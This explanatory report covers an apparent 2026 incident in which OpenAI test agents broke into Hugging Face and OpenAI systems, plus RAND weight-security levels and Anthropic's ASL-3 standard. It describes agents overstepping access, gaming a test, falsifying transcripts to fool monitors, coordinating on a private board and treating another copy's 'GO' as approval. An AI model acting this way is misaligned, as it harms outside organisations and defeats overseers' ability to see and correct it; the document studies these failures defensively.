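On 8 July the agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board.

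On 10 July an agent found 14 working access keys belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents used these keys and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into its servers. By the end of the attack, they had run their own commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained access keys for the company's internal messaging platform. They had also used accounts at four other online services, one of them to store stolen material.

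*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible because the named weakness could not be used in the way the task required. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flags from public information. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed the scoring program would also check whether they had found the flag by the intended route.

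OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July announcement that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke in mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of that program did not check the route, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

These findings have some limits. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the reviewers say nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's investigation, so the account of the warnings in May comes only from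 OpenAI, which failed to act on them.

### How the two companies found the same attacker

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones, flagged the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach. The main attack had run over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

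On 16 July Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it could not identify the model. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff had tried to analyse the record of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

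On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had affected any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected odd use of accounts connected with the package service. The investigation showed that agents had also been breaking into OpenAI's research network. That same day, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool.

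OpenAI's investigators found access keys for Hugging Face among the files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the keys because of the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its records. It took nine days from the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers to establish where they came from. OpenAI made the connection because of an alert about its own network, which the agents were attacking separately. If the agents had not attacked that network, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face.

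OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day. It had kept quiet about the 2023 break-in for fifteen months, but this time it could hardly stay silent because the victim had already gone public and called in the authorities. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, according to Fortune (2026). The full technical report followed on 26 August, together with the review by Wijk and colleagues.

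### Pauses, new controls and official inquiries

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and, by 23 July, reported that it had shut down the family of research models that had led the attack. Six days later, its staff found another copy still in use. The company paused reinforcement learning training for its latest models intended for release, delayed its largest planned training run and moved some engineers to security work. It also tightened its test environments so that one compromised machine should no longer give agents access to the internet.

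For advanced models that use tools, software now also reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is the most useful of the changes because the staff on call in June saw no need to stop the run, and the default after such an alert is now to pause.

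OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved the monitoring by studying this attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform against a different one. Agents had also worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

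The public version of ChatGPT runs with more safeguards. When OpenAI later ran the models with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to break into the test's infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Customers are therefore probably at less risk than the attack suggests. A developer also needs its strongest barriers around its test machines, because it deliberately switches off the other protections there.

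In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. At the end of the month an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

Criminal charges look less likely. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against breaking into computers. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A jury convicted the student who wrote it, Robert Morris, even though he had not meant to cause damage. However, Morris had written the worm to enter other people's computers. The Act punishes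 intentional access, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Schneier also pointed out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. It would have been harder to resolve, because OpenAI and Hugging Face could confirm the source only by comparing their records.

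### Similar incidents at other developers

Other developers soon reported their own incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly, and Meta reported an incident in early August. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

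In late September, Mills (2026) reported a far larger number in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The count covers any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard, setting up a message board, leaving a test environment, hijacking a website or trying to evade monitoring. It includes failed attempts and some tests in which the company was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anybody.

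Such a total depends heavily on how much a company tests. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could complete its task only by leaving its test environment, and it tried to do so in 1.5 percent of runs. A million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents. A careful developer that runs many difficult tests may therefore report more incidents than a careless one, so ranking companies by the raw number, whether in a law or a newspaper, would discourage testing.

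That month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and reports described a breach of an Australian government website and attempted breaches of American ones. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

### Treating AI agents as insiders

In June 2026, a month before the attack, Pistillo and colleagues proposed in a memo to the US government that organisations deal with AI agents under their insider-risk policies. The memo comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network. It recommends that an agency test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and decide in advance which behaviour would lead it to lose access. These steps correspond to the screening, monitoring and withdrawal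 of security clearances that agencies already use for people. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face case, recommending least privilege and short-lived passwords for the accounts that software uses.

The early events at OpenAI fit the proposal well. The agents set up their first message board without breaking in, because the shared password gave them the access they needed. A separate password for each agent would have made it easier to trace who was doing what, but it would probably not have been enough, since the agents set up the second board without the shared password after OpenAI withdrew it in early July. They then went beyond their permitted access, as Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly did when he used his badge to get near a meeting room he had no right to enter.

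The memo overstates the similarity, though, when it calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Several of the usual measures work differently for agents or don't work at all.

**Vetting** assumes that a person's past predicts their future conduct. Agents running on the same model may behave in opposite ways depending on what they have just read. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Others had doubts but joined anyway. The closest equivalent to vetting is a test before release, and this attack took place during such a test.

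**Deterrence** relies on the threat of losing a job or going to prison, and neither threat applies to an agent. The agents did react to the prospect of a check, but mainly by researching how to alter their transcripts to pass it.

**Dismissal** is in one way easier with a model than with an employee. OpenAI could stop every copy of the model by locking away its weights, whereas a dismissed employee keeps what they know. But agents built on a different OpenAI model had already found keys and code left behind by earlier agents, and used them to regain administrator rights on 19 July. A company that shuts down a model also has to remove whatever the model left on the network.

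Having many copies of an agent also weakens two-party authorisation. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Approval from another copy of the same model adds little protection, because both copies may make the same mistake. The approval has to come from a person, or at least through a channel that agents can't write to. Nobody could approve thousands of actions an hour, so a company would have to require approval only for a few serious steps, such as connecting to another organisation's systems.

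Agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect, because a company can record everything an agent does and read its written reasoning without invading anyone's privacy. Employees would rightly object to being monitored that closely.

Software can count as an insider, although the word suggests a person with a grievance or a foreign paymaster, because the usual definitions depend on access and harm. They include careless employees for the same reason. A company can therefore take away an agent's password without deciding whether the agent has a motive. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune.

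That answers whom the policy should cover, but it doesn't help a company spot trouble early. Insider-risk programmes look for signs such as debts, resentment and unexplained contacts abroad, and an agent shows none of these. At OpenAI, the agents that caused the trouble mostly had tasks no model had ever solved and put an unusually large amount of reasoning into them. Developers can look for that combination before a test begins. They can also give agents an acceptable way to stop, and OpenAI now trains its models to report that a task is broken rather than keep looking for a way around it.

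## RAND's security levels: matching defences to attackers

An AI company needs very different defences against a hobbyist, a criminal group and an intelligence service, though all three may want the same model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), sorts attackers into five classes by the people, money and time they can spend. It also describes five levels of security, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Developers and officials now commonly use the levels as shorthand, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers refers to them.

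The framework covers only the copying of model weights, which are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a large model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo adds that a thief avoids paying for talent and infrastructure, which those figures leave out. The framework does not cover sabotage, training data or source code, or most of what attackers took or changed in the cases from Google to Hugging Face.

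### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People | Budget | Time | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | One, with limited expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | A hobbyist |
| **OC2** | One capable professional | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | A professional hacker, or a skilled group making a low-priority attack |
| **OC3** | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Several months | A criminal syndicate, industrial spies, a disgruntled employee |
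| **OC4** | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| **OC5** | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Several years | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. A company's exposure therefore depends on both a state's capability and how much it wants the company's model.

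The budgets understate a state's advantage because they cover a single operation. A state already has trained staff, legal cover and access to communications networks. It may also have found a flaw in a widely used program years ago for another purpose, and reusing it costs very little.

### The 38 routes to the weights

Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors (methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights) in nine categories:

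- **Running unauthorised code** (4 vectors): using flaws in software, whether or not the maker knows about them
- **Compromising credentials** (4): tricking staff, cracking passwords, finding exposed ones, or widening the rights of a stolen account
- **Undermining access control** (4): breaking the encryption or the login system itself
- **Bypassing the main defences** (3): finding a badly configured system, a forgotten copy or a weaker way to log in
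- **AI-specific attacks** (5): for example, tampering with machine-learning software, writing a prompt that makes the server run code, or distilling the model
- **Unusual access to data or networks** (3): wiretapping, reaching computers that have no outside connection, or reading the signals that equipment gives off
- **Physical access** (7): anything from leaving an infected USB stick in the car park to an armed break-in or a military takeover
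- **Supply chain** (3): attacking the makers of the company's equipment, its software components or the vendors who hold its data
- **Human intelligence** (5): bribery, extortion, planted employees, pressure through investors or business partners, and access that the company's own leaders agree to

Attackers have used most of these methods against real organisations. For the rest, Nevo and colleagues relied on specialists who expected attackers to use the method soon or who knew of secret cases. Strong defences in one category don't protect a company in the others. For example, good encryption doesn't stop a bribed administrator, and careful hiring doesn't protect a copy that somebody left on the wrong server.

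### How likely each attack is to succeed

Each attack has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The score applies to one operation against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The score also takes into account whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk.

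| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding and using an unknown software flaw** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Planting a trained candidate on the staff** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Finding an unknown flaw, or zero-day, mainly takes skill, and the attacker can do it from another country. A good criminal group therefore has a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. Planting an employee takes recruitment, training and years of patience, and the agent risks arrest. Criminals rarely manage it, but the most capable states very probably can. A state that regularly plants employees can use agents it trained long before it chose the target, because technology companies look for similar qualities in candidates.

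Attackers can use other human methods without a state's backing. Bribery and extortion each score 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so a criminal syndicate has roughly the same chance of success as an ordinary intelligence operation. Recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for, and they can adapt their story to the employee. For example, someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may help a stranger who claims to want to slow it down.

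A low score is less reassuring when many attackers try. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer targeted by thousands of hobbyists therefore can't ignore an attack just because any one hobbyist would probably fail.

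Nevo and colleagues placed each protective measure in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for the attack it counters. Protection against unknown flaws therefore starts at SL2, and protection against planted employees at SL4. Nine attacks in the table score 1 for the first three classes and higher for a state, although the number given in the text is eight. A company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered these attacks, which include planting employees, reading a machine's electromagnetic signals and putting pressure on a company through its investors.

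### What each level adds

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The measures listed in RAND (2024) range from password rules to the design of data centres.

SL1 is ordinary good practice and reliably stops only the least capable attackers. Staff log in with a password and a second check, install software updates within two weeks, and have only the access their role requires. A log records who opened the weights. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy established security products, because products they build themselves are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones.

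At SL2 the weights stay encrypted on servers and never go onto a laptop. The company prevents or searches for stray copies, gives staff physical security keys for logging in, has outside specialists test its systems and keeps a team on call day and night. The whole development team may still have access. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

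At SL3, even researchers with permission to use the weights can no longer open the file directly. RAND describes three alternatives. Researchers may use only functions that the security team has checked, such as sending in text and receiving the model's answer. They may run any code on a machine that restricts how much data can leave it. Or they may work freely on an isolated network in a room that they enter and leave without electronic devices. RAND sets a maximum of 100 people for the output-limited machine, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies of the weights.

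The limit on output works because the weights are so large. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte a month. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a dishonest researcher would need more than 83 years to copy them, and fifty researchers working together would need 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, because a thief can store each number less precisely and may need only part of the model. At a tenth of the size, the single researcher would need about eight years and the group of fifty would need two months.

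SL3 also requires an insider-risk programme. The company checks the background of every employee, rescreens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains everyone to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study that looked at convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40 percent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That figure supports the training, but behaviour often looks suspicious only once people know about the crime, and the study doesn't show how many honest employees behaved the same way.

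At SL3, changes to sensitive code need two approvals, and the company hires a team of elite hackers to test its defences by attacking it with real employee credentials. The security department has at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger, so a company of 4,000 would need 200. The company maintains two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight.

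At SL4 the company assumes that the attacker knows many flaws that nobody else has found, and no longer trusts software alone to protect the weights. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and the machines that store the weights do nothing else. The company bans unauthorised devices, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors. This level reduces convenience and productivity noticeably more than the previous ones.

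SL4 also includes confidential computing. Encryption normally protects a file while a computer stores or sends it, but the computer has to decrypt the file to use it. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine may then be able to read it. With confidential computing, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, and it receives the key only after proving that it is running an approved program. To read the weights, an employee with full control of the server would have to defeat the chip or find a flaw in that program.

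At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when it is using them to serve customers. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and guards and inspections prevent even approved staff from carrying out large amounts of data. The company writes its own software or buys it from an extremely reliable source, and protects executives and staff who handle sensitive material. Faults may take longer to repair, because engineers can't connect outside equipment to the network. RAND describes SL1 as likely to stop amateurs, but is more cautious about SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

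### One year or five

Nevo and colleagues thought that companies could carry out most of the urgent measures within about a year if they gave them priority:

- writing a security plan that covers every kind of threat to the weights
- keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems
- reducing the number of people with access
- hardening the interfaces through which staff and customers use the model
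- setting up an insider-risk programme
- building several layers of defence
- hiring outside red teams that can imitate realistic attackers

RAND added confidential computing to its urgent list, although it is harder to implement than the other measures on it and was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly on its value.

Other measures may take about five years. They include physical limits on the connections between the weights and the outside world, special hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights, and isolated networks large enough for training and research. Companies can't buy most of this ready-made, so Nevo and colleagues advised developers to start early, but doubted they would do so without outside encouragement. In 2024 nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and RAND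 expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

The first revision of an SL5 standard followed in May 2026. RAND had avoided calling its own lists a standard because it wanted security teams to adapt them. A standard is more useful to customers and regulators, who need requirements that an inspector can check, but it doesn't supply the missing hardware.

### The insider who works for a state

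RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates, so SL3 is the first level meant to stop them. An employee has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate would have to gain. RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. SL3 includes the measures for both because they overlap only partly.

The scale ranks attackers by their resources, which is a problem because insiders are defined by their access, and a well-resourced attacker can gain access by recruiting someone. RAND's classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation may have an insider as well as its hundred specialists. By RAND's scores, an operation of that size has a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery against a company with basic security.

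A company that claims SL3 is therefore claiming that it can probably stop an employee who acts alone or for a criminal group. The claim doesn't cover an employee working for an intelligence service, because that would be at least an OC4 operation.

SL3 still offers some protection against a researcher working for a state. A limit of one gigabyte a month slows the researcher down in the same way whoever is paying. But the state can weaken this protection by providing a tool that defeats the limit, recruiting the colleague who has to give the second approval, or teaching both of them how to pass the regular screening. How well SL3 works depends on how much of this help the state provides, which the company can't know in advance.

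Even after an incident, a company may not know whether the insider meant to help a foreign state. This remains unclear in the cases of Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan. An incident that looks like ordinary dishonesty may be an intelligence operation, so a company that could interest a foreign state should plan its insider-risk programme with SL4 in mind, even if it only claims SL3.

Customers and regulators should also ask which parts of the company a claim of SL3 covers. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, the public service and installation on a customer's own machines. Strong protection of the public service does little to prevent theft if researchers keep a less secure copy. The claim also concerns only the weights, so it would not have covered the designs that Ding took or the meetings that Alfozan allegedly recorded.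 Anthropic has its own standard, which divides attackers at a different point.

### Why know-how is harder to lock up

RAND's July 2026 study extends the framework to algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. A company that protects its insights still needs to protect its weights, partly because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. It may aim for different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

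The limit on output protects model weights much better than training methods, so the two need different defences. At one gigabyte a month, a terabyte of weights takes decades to copy. A page describing a new training method takes up about three kilobytes, so the same limit allows more than 300,000 such pages a month. No limit that still allows useful work can stop a single page, and an employee who remembers the method can take it without copying anything.

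Insights also exist in several forms at once, and protecting one form leaves the others exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore don't assign specific controls to each kind of insight. They suggest that a company consider an insight's size, who needs it, where it exists, whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model, and how long it will stay valuable. There is little point in spending years protecting a method that competitors will discover within weeks.

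The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly require ordinary good practice. At ISL3 the company formally classifies its information, separates parts of its network and runs an insider-risk programme. ISL4 and ISL5 may involve shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

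The higher levels probably disrupt work more when applied to insights than to weights. A company can put weights behind a strong interface while other work continues normally. To protect insights, it has to restrict conversations between colleagues, which slows research. A company might reasonably accept this for a few exceptional discoveries but not for all its research.

### Where the leading companies stand

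RAND doesn't inspect companies or certify their level, so every public estimate is a matter of judgement. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues wrote that leading developers had not yet fully carried out the urgent measures, several of which belong to SL3. They also reported that many of their experts believed numerous organisations already had many of the lower-level measures in place. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading developers might already be following the practices of ISL1 and ISL2 and could probably begin work on ISL3. Together these statements suggest that leading developers are around the second level, with parts of the third in place. AI 2027, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, similarly places its fictional leading company at SL2.

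The break-ins of 2026 provide a rough check on these estimates. Hacktron's researchers, who reached OpenAI's code repository, were highly skilled, but their operation was short and cheap enough to be closer to OC2 than to OC3. Their success makes it hard to believe that the systems around the weights were well above SL2 at the time. Those systems could still have met SL2, which is meant to stop most such attempts but not all, and the researchers did not try to take any weights.

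AI agents also make the attacker classes less stable. RAND defines each class by what a certain number of people could do, so an amateur whose agents do the work of ten professionals belongs in a higher class than their budget suggests. Nevo and colleagues marked seven kinds of attack that they expected to change very quickly, including tricking staff and cracking passwords but not finding unknown software flaws. Two years later, OpenAI's test agents used unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. Those agents ran on unreleased models without the usual safeguards, which an amateur can't easily obtain. Even so, the low scores that RAND gave amateurs and lone professionals for this attack are probably out of date, and a company that met SL2 in 2024 may need stronger measures to stop the same people now.

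### Objections and the authors' replies

The scores rest on opinion, not on how often companies with a given measure suffer a breach, which an insurer would want to know. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 worked for leading AI companies and only two specialised in insider threats. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Co-author Dan Lahav worked for Pattern Labs, now the red-teaming company Irregular, and the measures they recommend include outside red-teaming.

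*Securing AI Model Weights* argues that counting only known breaches would understate the danger. Advanced intruders often remain undetected for years, and national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the best-equipped state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND's researchers also overruled experts who called an attack impossible when there was evidence that someone had carried it out.

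This is a good argument against relying on breach counts alone, but it doesn't show that the experts' numbers are right. The experts also disagreed, most of all about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They widely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, so those lists deserve more confidence than the ones for SL4 and SL5. Once companies have fixed the flaws that red teams find, they could improve the evidence by publishing how often teams of a known size and budget succeeded.

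A second dispute is over how much security measures hinder research. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless only a few tens of people have access, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on model output, which some considered extremely useful and others both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Nevo and colleagues argue that better interfaces ease much of the conflict, because they let researchers keep using a model without being able to copy it.

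That answer is convincing for researchers who only need a model's outputs. But the paper concedes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) require full access to the weights and don't meet the conditions of SL3. Testers use interpretability to look for hidden triggers, so a company that tightens access without adapting these tools may reduce the risk of theft but make sabotage harder to detect.

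The levels serve no purpose for developers who publish their weights, since anyone can download a copy. Nevo and colleagues exclude models with published weights. They take no position on which models a company should publish, but say the choice should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also take no position on publishing research methods, and describe the question of whether wide sharing benefits society as highly contested.

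Their neutrality is reasonable, but it means that a company can't use the framework alone to decide which level it needs. The company also has to consider whether a free model can do nearly the same things as its own. If one can, five years of work towards SL5 will protect little more than a short commercial lead. The case for that work is much stronger when the company's model has dangerous abilities that no public model has.

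## Anthropic's security standard and the attackers it leaves out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include a security standard in which Anthropic promises to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and lists the attackers it excludes. RAND designed its similarly named SL3 to stop a dishonest employee who acts alone, but ASL-3 excludes any employee who can get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic adopted that exclusion eight days before the release.

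### What triggers the standard

The standard comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023. The policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the protection a model needs once Anthropic can no longer rule out that the model has crossed one. The threshold behind the 2025 decision is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

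Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some test tasks related to these weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 as a precaution and reserved the right to withdraw it if further tests showed the model was less dangerous.

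ASL-3 also has rules against misuse by customers. Filters scan customers' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, so the filters are of little use unless the weights are secure.

### Who is covered

The standard sorts attackers as follows.

| | Covered | Not covered |
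|---|---|---|
| **Insiders** | Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and any insider working for a state |
| **States** | Programmes that use common methods against many targets | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically, with new methods or through an insider |
| **Other outsiders** | Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with a state's resources or backing that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws |

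Anthropic calls the employees its standard covers "basic" insiders and those it excludes "sophisticated". The terms are misleading because they describe access, not skill. Even a careless researcher counts as sophisticated if they may request the model weights.

Anthropic leaves out the most capable states and groups because it expects tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they can already do. This argument is reasonable for a government with its own weapons laboratories, but it doesn't cover a government that wants the model's weights so that it can catch up in AI, or a researcher who might sell them to anybody.

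The standard also protects only the weights, so it would not have covered the Slack messages that Cathedral read in 2026. Anthropic says its wider security programme does cover customers' data and other intellectual property.

### The main measures

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement that accompanied the report, mentions more than 100 security controls. Most are common at companies that take security seriously.

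Access to the weights requires two-party authorisation. An employee who needs them must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one account therefore can't open the weights with that account alone, and the security team has fewer open permissions to watch.

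Staff laptops can run only programs on an approved list, which stops simple malicious software. Changes to some sensitive code need extra reviews, and every change carries a cryptographic signature showing who made it. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes to save engineers time. If Claude also wrote the change, its review is less independent than a second person's would be.

The company also sets traps for intruders. These can be decoy files or machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any access, even by an employee, is a warning sign.

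Some of Anthropic's security controls still had exceptions in May 2025. The company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do, but did not say how many exceptions there were.

### Limits on outgoing data

The least common measure is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Like RAND's limit on output, it relies on the size of the file. If the weights take up S bytes and the connection carries r bits a second, copying them out takes

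t = 8S / r

seconds, since a byte is eight bits. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes. At 100 megabits a second, it leaves in 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. A thief who started on a Friday evening would finish before most staff came back on Monday. At 1 megabit a second, the same file takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A security team that checked the totals only once a week would then see the theft when less than a tenth of the file had gone.

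Several things weaken this argument:

- **Compression** shortens the transfer. On RAND's assumption of a tenth of the file size, 93 days become about nine and 22 hours little more than two.
- **Normal traffic** needs room. A service that writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers to customers and use that whole capacity would need less than three days for a terabyte.
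- **Parallel routes** add up. Ten machines that may each send 1 megabit a second can together send ten, so the company has to limit the total as well as each connection.
- **Physical removal** avoids the network altogether. A portable drive that fits in a pocket can hold a terabyte. Anthropic counts stolen devices, surveillance equipment planted in offices and coerced employees among the attacks it considered, but these call for guards, locked ports and inspections.

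In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and gave no rates. It expected them to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. The 93 days therefore illustrate what such a control can achieve, but Anthropic wasn't known to have that particular control. RAND's proposed allowance of one gigabyte a month for each researcher is stricter still, at about 3 kilobits a second. Anthropic's work on the limits still had an immediate benefit, because the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could limit the flow.

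### The change eight days before activation

Anthropic's security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders since 14 May 2025, when the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect. In its list of updates, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" to a footnote. Until then, according to Anthropic, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That exception did not cover a researcher who had access to the weights but no connection to a foreign state.

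On 23 May, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack a year later, doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had access to "systems that process model weights", or what the phrase meant. If it covers everyone whose access to a model isn't limited to a tightly restricted interface, it may include a large share of the technical staff.

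His best argument is that a company that doesn't aim to stop its own employees will also struggle to stop outside criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Two-party authorisation partly addresses this, but an intruder can wait until a colleague has approved the employee's access and then use it.

Greenblatt also pointed out that employees can judge their company's security simply by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under the new wording, the company may still meet the standard even if an employee could steal them easily.

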